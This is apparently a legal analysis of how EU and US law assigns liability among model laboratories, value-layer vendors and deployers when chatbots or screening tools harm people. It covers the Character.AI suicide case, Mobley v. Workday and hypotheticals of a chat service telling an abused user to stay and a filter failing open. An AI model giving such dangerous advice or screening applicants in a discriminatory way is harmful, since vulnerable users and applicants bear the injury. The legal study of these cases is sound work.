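The 2026 amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25. The rest of the Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcement, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities |
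| 2 August 2025 | Duties for AI Act providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 25 and the other main high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

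Older systems also get more time. If a vendor puts an admissions tool on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply to it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but that deadline might not cover a private school's tool as it would a state school's. The amendment doesn't settle whether rewriting the principles in a value layer counts as a significant design change, and a vendor would presumably argue that editing text doesn't.

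The delay occurred because official technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one such standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that it keeps up to date.

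Guidance on the value chain is also missing. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 25 but sets no deadline. The AI Office was working on them in June 2026, along with guidelines on substantial modification, but the law firm Arendt's timetable, *AI Act*, lists the Article 25 guidelines under "no specific timeline". Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were in draft, with comments due by 23 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk might be narrower than many firms expect, which could affect a vendor that hopes to argue its admissions tool merely summarises essays.

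The AI Office may develop and recommend model contract terms for paragraph 4, but it doesn't have to, and nobody is required to use them. If it does develop them, it must publish them free of charge. The European Commission's *Procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) contains clauses for buying high-risk AI, but the Commission prepared them for public bodies and calls them a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. A private school could borrow from them, but it would still have to draft the clauses a value layer needs most, on who may change the principles and how much notice the vendor must give.

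## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The user in the family-advice example would seek compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rather than the AI Act. The Directive replaces rules from 1985 and takes effect on 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning that they must pay for the harm their defective products cause even if they took every care. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud.

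The user would have to prove that the chat service was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone at the charity, the vendor or the model provider was careless.

### Where the new rules apply

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December to pass theirs. Several will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 less than four months before that date. The table adds later news from Germany and Austria.

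| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its implementing law in October, and the law applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands were also expected to vote in the autumn. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria consulted the public on a draft until 12 November but had no government bill before parliament by 4 December.

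In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret the existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December. The original text had 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, until the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. If a provider replaces the model behind an existing chat service in February 2027 without changing the interface,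 the service could still legally become a new product.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The Directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Its recitals add that courts should treat anyone who is a provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. If the charity offers the chat under its own name, it presents itself as the manufacturer, even though its staff wrote none of the software.

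The charity might escape liability on another ground, because the Directive applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Free products can qualify, and the recitals mention products made for publicly funded services. A chat service that runs on donations is harder to classify. If a court decided that the charity's activity wasn't commercial, the user could still sue the vendor, which charged the charity 2,000 a month.

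A firm that makes only a component is also liable if its defective component makes the whole product defective. A component can be any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer builds into a product or connects to it. That includes digital services the product needs to work, so a model that a laboratory runs on its own servers would probably count. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the injured person can't find any responsible firm in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one, and a distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable.

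Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes a hazard, creates one or increases the risk. The amount of computation is irrelevant, so the fine-tuning run that was 56,000 times too small to make a vendor the model's provider under the AI Act could still make the vendor a manufacturer under the directive if the run taught the model to recommend reconciliation to people in danger.

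Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds an exempt model into a paid product is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the product, and the user can't sue the model's developer under the Directive.

Manufacturers of digital products also stay responsible after the sale. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within its control, including updates it allows another firm to supply. A vendor that lets its laboratory update the model therefore can't easily argue that the service was safe at launch and that the laboratory later made it defective.

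### The damage it covers

The Directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data not used for professional purposes, and damage to property unless the owner used the property only for work. The user's medical bills and lost earnings qualify. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't by themselves create liability under the Directive. The child whom the church schools' admissions tool marked down for having separated parents would have no claim, although the AI Act classifies that tool as high-risk. The two laws protect people against different things, so a vendor can face strict duties under the AI Act without being liable under the Directive.

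### Software or information?

*What's the worst that could happen?* (2021), a blog post, discusses a lawsuit over a health tip printed in the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung in December 2016. A herbalist priest recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but the newspaper said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, sued the publisher under the 1985 rules and lost. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an article with inaccurate health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

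2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by a London barristers' chambers, sets out the reasoning. Health advice is a service, and the 1985 rules did not cover services. The advice also did not make the newspaper itself defective, because a defect has to be inherent to the product and nothing was wrong with the paper and ink.

A vendor's lawyer would start from this case and argue that the user, like the reader with the horseradish, read some words, acted on them and got hurt. EU lawmakers set a similar limit in the new Directive's recitals, where they state that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software".

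But the user has the stronger argument. A newspaper carries advice that somebody has already written, whereas a chat service produces its advice by running software, which the recitals describe as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The harmful answer comes from the instructions, the filter and the model's training, which are inherent to the product as a priest's column is not inherent to newsprint. The recitals also give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that counts as a component. That data is information, but it affects how the product works.

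A court could still side with the vendor by holding that the Directive covers AI that steers a car or doses a patient, and that a chatbot whose only output is words is closer to a newspaper. That would leave most harm from chatbots outside the Directive, which is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' decision to name AI systems without such an exception. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, approves the result in Krone but not all of the Court's arguments, so the Court's reasoning may not extend far beyond newspapers. No court has yet applied the new text to a chatbot.

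Even if the finished chat service is a product, the vendor's layer may not be one, depending on how the vendor delivers it.

| What the vendor supplies | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A document of principles, which the charity's programmers paste into their own system | Information |
| The same principles, which the vendor's server adds to every request | Part of a software service |
| A filter or router | Software |
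| A collection of religious texts, as files | Information |
| A service that searches those texts and passes extracts to the model | Software |
| A fine-tuned model | Software |

The document of principles is the hardest to classify. It could be treated like an e-book or source code, since it does nothing until somebody runs it, or as a component, since it is an intangible item that the charity built into its product. The recitals exclude information from being a product, but one of them refers to cases "where the component itself is a product", which suggests that some components are not. A lawyer could therefore argue that the vendor is liable for its text as a component even though nobody could sue over the text alone. But the recital on information also rules out applying product liability rules to the content of digital files, so a cautious judge would probably reject that argument.

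If so, a vendor could greatly reduce its exposure by emailing its principles instead of running a server. It would be strictly liable for a paragraph about reconciliation that makes no exception for violence if it supplied the paragraph through a server, but not if it emailed the same text. The user would still have a claim against the manufacturer of the finished chat service, but that manufacturer might be a charity with little money.

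### A product that works as specified

In the failure by design, the layer worked as the vendor intended, but that alone is not a defence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts judge this by the expectations of the public at large. A car without brakes is defective even if the designer left them out on purpose.

The vendor has a serious reply. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users, and someone who opens a chat service that openly puts reconciliation first can't expect a secular counsellor's advice. A court that called advice favouring reconciliation unsafe in general would also come close to ruling on religious doctrine.

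But a judge doesn't have to decide whether marriages should last. The public can accept that a religious service will discourage divorce and still expect it not to advise patience to someone with fresh bruises. The needs of the intended users count against the vendor here, because some people who write to the service about trouble at home will be in danger.

According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen that the service doesn't give professional advice would therefore do little to protect the charity. A notice before the first message, with a shelter's number and a clear statement that the chat can't deal with violence, might do more. It would change how people use the service, and some of those in danger would leave before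 getting any advice.

Marketing can raise the level of safety that people may expect from a product. Gloo's description of its models' responses as "aligned and designed to be safe" may be too vague to enforce as a contract term, but a judge could still consider it because it is part of how Gloo presents its product. However, the user can't win merely by showing that a competitor's layer would have given the shelter's number, because a better product on the market does not by itself make another one defective.

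### Getting the evidence

The vendor holds most of the records that would explain the night's events. Under the Directive, a user who presents a plausible claim can get a court order for relevant evidence the defendant holds, and the recitals extend this to documents the defendant would have to compile. Judges must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

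The duty applies to the firms the user has sued. National law decides whether other firms must hand anything over, so suing only the charity would be unwise if the vendor has the logs. The duty also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and it is unclear what happens if the vendor deleted its logs under an ordinary retention policy before anyone complained.

Judges must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the judge must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity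 and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Causation is probably the user's weakest point. The user read the advice, decided to stay and was then attacked by someone else, whereas an exploding battery burns people without any decision on their part. A court could still reasonably treat an assault as the typical result of advising a person to stay with a violent partner. The firms would look for evidence that the user had already decided to stay, perhaps in earlier messages.

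### The three failures in court

**Failure by design.** The user can sue the charity as the manufacturer under whose name the service ran. If the vendor ran the layer as a service, the user can also sue the vendor as the maker of a defective component. The laboratory could use a defence reserved for component makers, who are not liable if they prove that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions its manufacturer gave them. The model followed a family-first rule added after the laboratory supplied the model, so the defence would probably succeed unless the user could show that a safe model should give emergency information whatever its instructions.

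The vendor might try the same defence against the charity. It would have a good case if the charity had written the rule and insisted on no exceptions. If the charity had only picked an option from a menu, as Gloo's customers do with its three traditions, the defence should fail because the vendor designed what the option does.

The user's easiest case is a filter's **failure to apply**. When a product meant to prevent damage fails to do so, that failure counts toward a finding that it is defective, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. Under the recitals, a product may also be defective if it relies on an internet connection and doesn't stay safe when the connection drops. A filter that lets every answer through when its server times out resembles both. The charity and the vendor would be liable, and the rarity of such timeouts would not help the vendor. If the charity's programmer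 had instead connected the service to an unfiltered address by mistake, the filter would have worked for anyone who used it, and the vendor could blame the charity's design.

A **failure by interaction** is easier to deal with under strict liability than under a fault-based rule, because the manufacturer of the finished service is liable if the whole is unsafe, even if no single part is. Here the manufacturer would be the charity, or the vendor if the charity's work is not commercial.

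To hold the component makers liable as well, the user has to show that a component was defective. Judges must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used alongside the component. The vendor knew which model its layer ran on and could have tested whether a demand for short replies removed the helpline number. The laboratory is in a better position than the vendor because it has thousands of customers and could foresee only in general terms that some would demand short replies.

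Either firm could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This "development risk" defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so the firm's own ignorance isn't enough. The defence is weak here because a few hundred test conversations would have revealed the problem. Finland's draft law doesn't allow it, according to the survey *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026).

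In all three versions, the partner's violence doesn't reduce what the firms owe. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The lawmakers' example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the wording covers a violent partner equally well. The firms could still argue that the advice did not cause the assault, but if the court finds that it did, they owe the full 200,000. A court may reduce the award if the user was at fault, but it would be harsh to blame someone for following the advice that made the product defective.

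### Who pays whom

When several firms are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the user can collect the whole 200,000 from any one of them. The firm that pays can then claim shares from the others under national law. For example, a court might hold all three firms liable and assign 60% to the vendor, 30% to the laboratory and 10% to the charity.

| What happens | Vendor bears | Laboratory bears | Charity bears |
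|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm pays its share | 120,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| The vendor is insolvent, and the others split its share in proportion, as German law provides | 0 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| The charity pays first, and its contract caps the vendor's liability to it at 6,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 134,000 |
| The charity pays first, and it has waived recourse against the vendor | 0 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

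The user receives 200,000 in every row. Article 15 prevents a firm from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, and national law can't set a ceiling on that liability either. The firms can still use contracts to shift the loss between themselves. A cap like Gloo's could move 114,000 of the loss from the vendor to the charity, and an indemnity like Gloo's could make the charity repay whatever the vendor had paid.

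The Directive even protects one kind of waiver, in which a manufacturer agrees not to seek recourse from a small software maker whose component it builds into its product. "Small" means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in either turnover or total assets, counting linked companies. The provision is meant to protect innovation by small firms, but in this case the waiver would protect the firm that wrote the harmful rule at the expense of a charity. Freeman and colleagues note that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left the provision out. The German government said that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements, so a waiver could probably have the same effect there.

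### What still depends on fault

The Directive leaves other claims under national law intact. The child whom the admissions tool marked down could sue for discrimination, though the parents might never find out that the tool had a family-first rule. A user could argue that the charity was negligent to leave the chat running at night with nobody on duty, or that a vendor was negligent to sell written principles with no exception for violence. Such claims matter most when the Directive doesn't apply because the vendor supplied only information, the loss was purely financial or the service wasn't commercial. But a user who claims negligence has to prove carelessness, usually without the Directive's presumptions.

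In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued about it again in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. However, the Act gives an injured person no general right to compensation.

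## US lawsuits against suppliers: Google in the Character.AI case, and Workday

The United States has no federal law like the EU's Product Liability Directive, so a person injured by a chatbot's answer usually sues under state law, much of which judges have made case by case. Two lawsuits are especially useful for working out what a supplier might owe. In one, a mother sued Google over a chatbot app run by another company, Character.AI. In the other, a job applicant sued Workday, the maker of a screening tool, but not the employers that had used it.

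### The Character.AI case

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. According to those allegations, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer helped build a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a machine's words. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies. About a year later, the company launched Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters.

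In May 2023, Google began supplying Character.AI with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to Character.AI's model, and Google rehired both founders.

Sewell Setzer III downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023, when he was 14 and app stores rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. He grew attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which told him it loved him. He also used a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. His mental health and schoolwork declined, and in February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

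The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore outside product liability law. Some precedent supported them, because American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. One court had refused to apply product liability to a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, a Florida court let him sue over the app because his complaint was about its design rather than any idea in it.

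The Garcia court divided the mother's complaint in the same way. The app didn't check ages, had no way to report a problem, didn't let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court let the product claims go ahead so far as they arose from these design choices, but not where they were based on the ideas or expressions within the app.

In the case of the charity's user, a filter that lets answers through when a server times out is plainly a design choice, and so is a requirement for short replies. The failure by design is harder to classify. The vendor's decision to leave out an exception for violence sounds like a design choice, but the rule itself is an idea about marriage. A lawyer for the user would do better to challenge the missing safeguard than the belief in reconciliation.

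### How Google stayed in the case

Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court tested that against the component-parts rule, which many American courts take from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- **Defective part.** The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
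- **Substantial participation.** The supplier substantially took part in integrating its part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The rule protects firms that sell general-purpose parts. A company whose resin goes into ten thousand products would have to spend a lot to find out how each buyer uses it and write a warning for each use.

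Google would not have supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The court found that the cloud partnership amounted to substantial participation, because Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led a boy to treat its output as if it came from a person.

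The reasoning about chips is the weakest part of the order. Every customer of a hosted model depends on someone else's computers, so a broad reading would make every laboratory a participant in every app that uses its hosted models. The court cited a case in which a company had designed car seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn and still hadn't participated enough. Google's position was unusual because the founders, the technology and the computing all allegedly came from Google. The law professor Eric Goldman recounts in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the start-up's technology came from Google and some of it later returned there.

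Garcia also argued that Google was liable for aiding and abetting. This requires an underlying wrong that the helper substantially assisted and actually knew about, not just one it should have known about. Google's researchers had documented LaMDA's dangers, and the court held that this could support an inference that Google knew the start-up was distributing a defective product. On assistance, the court contrasted Google, which had allegedly tailored its services to one customer's needs, with Twitter, whose service was open to everyone. The Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of that service.

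An ordinary model provider faces little risk from the aiding claim while it knows nothing about a particular layer. That could change after a complaint. If the charity had sent the laboratory a transcript in which its model told a beaten user to be patient, and the laboratory had then helped the vendor keep the layer running unchanged, the user could argue that the laboratory knew what the layer was doing.

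### What the order settled

Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls a motion to dismiss a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. The Garcia order therefore establishes only that one trial court, applying Florida law, thought these allegations would, if proved, support all of Garcia's claims except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The order doesn't establish that Google supplied a component, that the app was defective or that the app caused a death, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

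Google disputed the facts as well as the law. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quoted a spokesperson saying that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic.

Garcia's case will not establish who was right, because the parties are settling. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*, reported that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several suits. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlements covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Dawn reported that the terms were undisclosed, so the public doesn't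 know whether Google paid, how much, or how the two companies divided the bill.

The order still matters in practice, because a supplier that can't get out of a case at this stage has to hand over documents and prepare for trial, and may prefer to settle.

### The component-parts rule and a value layer

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, says it is unsettled whether software like the charity's is a product, although some recent appellate decisions have classed ordinary apps as products. In a state that treats it as one, the charity's user could sue several firms, because every business that distributed a defective product can be liable for it. A charity that gives the service away might not be liable under this rule, because the rule applies to commercial sellers.

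A model that follows a customer's instruction to favour reconciliation is doing what customers pay for, and a part isn't defective merely because someone builds it into a bad product. A user suing the laboratory would have to show that a safe model keeps some behaviour that customers can't switch off. Anthropic's rule that Claude should give safety information in emergencies is one example. In many states a plaintiff proves a design defect by pointing to a reasonable alternative design, and a leading laboratory's published rule is good evidence that one exists.

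The laboratory is even less likely to meet the participation test if it only sold access on standard terms. Writing documentation and answering support tickets shouldn't change that, because under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a part isn't enough by itself. The laboratory is more likely to meet the test if its engineers choose the model version for this vendor, rewrite the family-first instructions to suit the model and test the two together. DeepSeek, for example, would look much more like a participant if it supplied the model for NurAI, the Malaysian chatbot, and its researchers also helped to build the product around it.

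Suppose the vendor tuned its layer for this one charity. It interviewed the staff, picked the model, drafted the principles and tried them on old conversations. That is substantial participation on almost any reading, and the vendor could be liable for the failure caused by the interaction between its layer and the model, even if the layer was harmless on every other model. But a supplier that builds a part to the buyer's specification, and takes no real part in the integration, isn't a participant. If the charity's manager had dictated the rule on reconciliation and the limit on reply length, and the vendor had only typed them in, the vendor would have a respectable defence. A court would probably decide the point from emails written at the design stage.

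| What went wrong | Model provider | Vendor that tuned the layer for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Failure by design | Liable only if a safe model should have overridden the instruction | Liable if a court treats the missing exception as a defect in the layer |
| Failure to apply | Not liable for a filter it didn't supply, unless the model's own answer was defective | Liable for a defective part |
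| Failure by interaction | Probably not liable, unless it helped with the integration | Liable as a participant, even if its part works well alone |

The table assumes that the layer is software. A vendor that emails a document of principles could avoid liability in much the same way as in Europe, because the document consists of ideas. The rule also favors vendors that stay out of integration. A vendor that sells one untested layer to a thousand charities takes less part in each integration than a vendor that studies its customer, although the second is more likely to notice the danger. The careless vendor could still be held liable under the defective-part test or for negligence, but it would be bad if lawyers began advising vendors not to take part in integration.

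A firm that puts its name on a product doesn't escape liability because another firm built the AI model inside it. Warnick (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, considers a manufacturer that embeds another firm's language model. Under bills then pending, the manufacturer would take on liability for the behaviour of a component that it didn't build and may not fully understand.

### Workday as the employer's agent

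Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), all of them rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday wasn't going to employ Mobley. His lawyers relied on three federal statutes, one covering race and other characteristics, one covering age and one covering disability. The duties in these statutes extend to "any agent" of an employer, as the Louisville Bar Association (2025) explains. His lawyers argued that the agent was Workday, the company, not its software.

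Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that on 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent of employers. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday their traditional function of deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the ruling depended heavily on how much decision-making authority the software had. A spreadsheet vendor, for example, doesn't become an employer's agent just because the employer uses its software to sort applicants.

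O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* describes a hypothetical that seems to have troubled the judge, in which a vendor knows its tool is designed to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges but the employer does not. If the vendor weren't an agent, the only firm that meant to discriminate might escape liability.

The judge also allowed a claim of disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Mobley alleged that the software could infer protected traits from details such as postcodes, colleges and graduation years. The court later conditionally certified a group of older applicants. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) treats that as an important step, but the certification is preliminary and lets others join the age claim without deciding who is right.

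The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint in March 2026, and Workday again asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. On 22 June Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's own discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday won on some other points. In July, Fellows (2026) wrote in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that the courts had yet to decide vendor liability. After more than three years, Mobley had established that he could argue his theory, but he had not established that Workday's software had discriminated against him.

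### When a customer delegates moral judgement

A value-layer vendor could become an agent in the same sense. Suppose a chain of care homes licenses a layer to screen job applicants for good character, and the layer counts volunteering at a church as evidence of it. The software rejects low scorers before anyone sees their applications. Muslim, Jewish and non-religious applicants score badly, and the managers don't know why.

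Federal law bans religious discrimination in hiring, and the care homes have handed the vendor a decision about character that they used to make themselves. That is close to Mobley's theory, and even closer to the hypothetical about Black colleges, because the vendor knows what its layer rewards. The argument would be weaker if the layer only wrote a paragraph on each applicant for a manager to read. But if the manager then rejected every low scorer without reading the paragraph, a court would have to decide whether the employer was still making the decision.

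Supplying moral principles does not by itself make a supplier the customer's agent. A consultant who writes an essay on good character influences the care homes' judgement, but the managers still have to apply it. The vendor becomes an agent when its system applies the principles to a person and the customer accepts the result. The laboratory's model does the scoring, but the laboratory is in a better position than the vendor because it never agreed to act for the vendor or the care homes. The care homes did not ask it to take over any hiring decision, and usually the vendor did not either.

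The agency theory helps the charity's user much less. The charity certainly delegated its job, since it left counselling entirely to the vendor's system at night. But no statute on bad advice extends an employer-style duty to "any agent", and the user can sue the vendor for its own negligence without one. Agency might matter more in a claim against the charity, which could be liable for the vendor's carelessness if it controlled how the vendor did the work, though a charity on terms like Gloo's controls very little.

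### Free speech and religion

The defendants in Garcia argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' messages because users have a right to receive speech. The court let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, as an earlier court had let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But it wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the messages were speech.

The court relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that when a company designs an algorithm to remove posts with a particular message, the algorithm carries out a human choice. If the company instead tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means, it is less clear that any person has chosen to express anything. The court thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second example.

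A value-layer vendor could do better with this argument than Character.AI did, because it can produce a written constitution, perhaps approved by theologians, that states the message the product is meant to carry. In the failure by design, the advice to be patient follows directly from that text, which makes it the vendor's speech. But the text also proves that the vendor chose the advice, so the vendor could hardly blame the model for it. In the failure to apply, the argument is nearly useless, because a server timeout doesn't express a belief.

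A religious vendor could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which parents sued the pastors who had counselled their son before he killed himself. California's highest court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. American judges are also reluctant to decide what counts as competent religious counselling, since they would have to choose between doctrines. The user's lawyer would answer that the pastors were sued for failing to act, whereas this product told a person with fresh bruises to stay. The vendor is also a software business with paying customers, and a jury can decide whether its filter worked without taking a position on divorce.

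### "We had no control over what they built"

A laboratory's most natural defence is that it couldn't control, or even see, what its customers built. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it. The law firm McCarter & English writes in *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability* that downstream changes allow upstream firms to argue that the defect arose later in the chain.

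The defence is strongest for a laboratory that publishes a model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the laboratory receives every instruction, can refuse some and can cut off a customer. In Garcia the court found a duty of care because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. On that reasoning a laboratory can owe a duty of care without knowing about the charity, as long as it can foresee that some customers will run advice services and that some users will be in danger.

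Suing for negligence also avoids the dispute over whether software is a product. An essay in Lawfare argues that courts should settle that dispute by looking at the purposes of product liability, not at whether a thing is tangible. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for claims about AI, partly because it applies to everyone. Negligence covers a model given away without a commercial motive, which product liability almost certainly doesn't.

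The user still has to prove that the firm's carelessness caused the injury. If the vendor was careless because it didn't test its layer, the user must show that testing would have exposed the problem and changed what the vendor released. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement. In a well-known case, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That reasoning would apply well to a layer for troubled families that nobody had tested on reports of violence.

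### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has removed one argument about control. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (known as AB 316) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The laboratory developed the model, the charity used it, and the vendor modified it if it fine-tuned it. A vendor that only added instructions may not have modified the model, but it certainly used it.

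The bill's author had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the law creates no new claim, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Late amendments clarified these points, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*. So although a vendor can't blame the AI itself, it can still argue that the laboratory trained the model badly.

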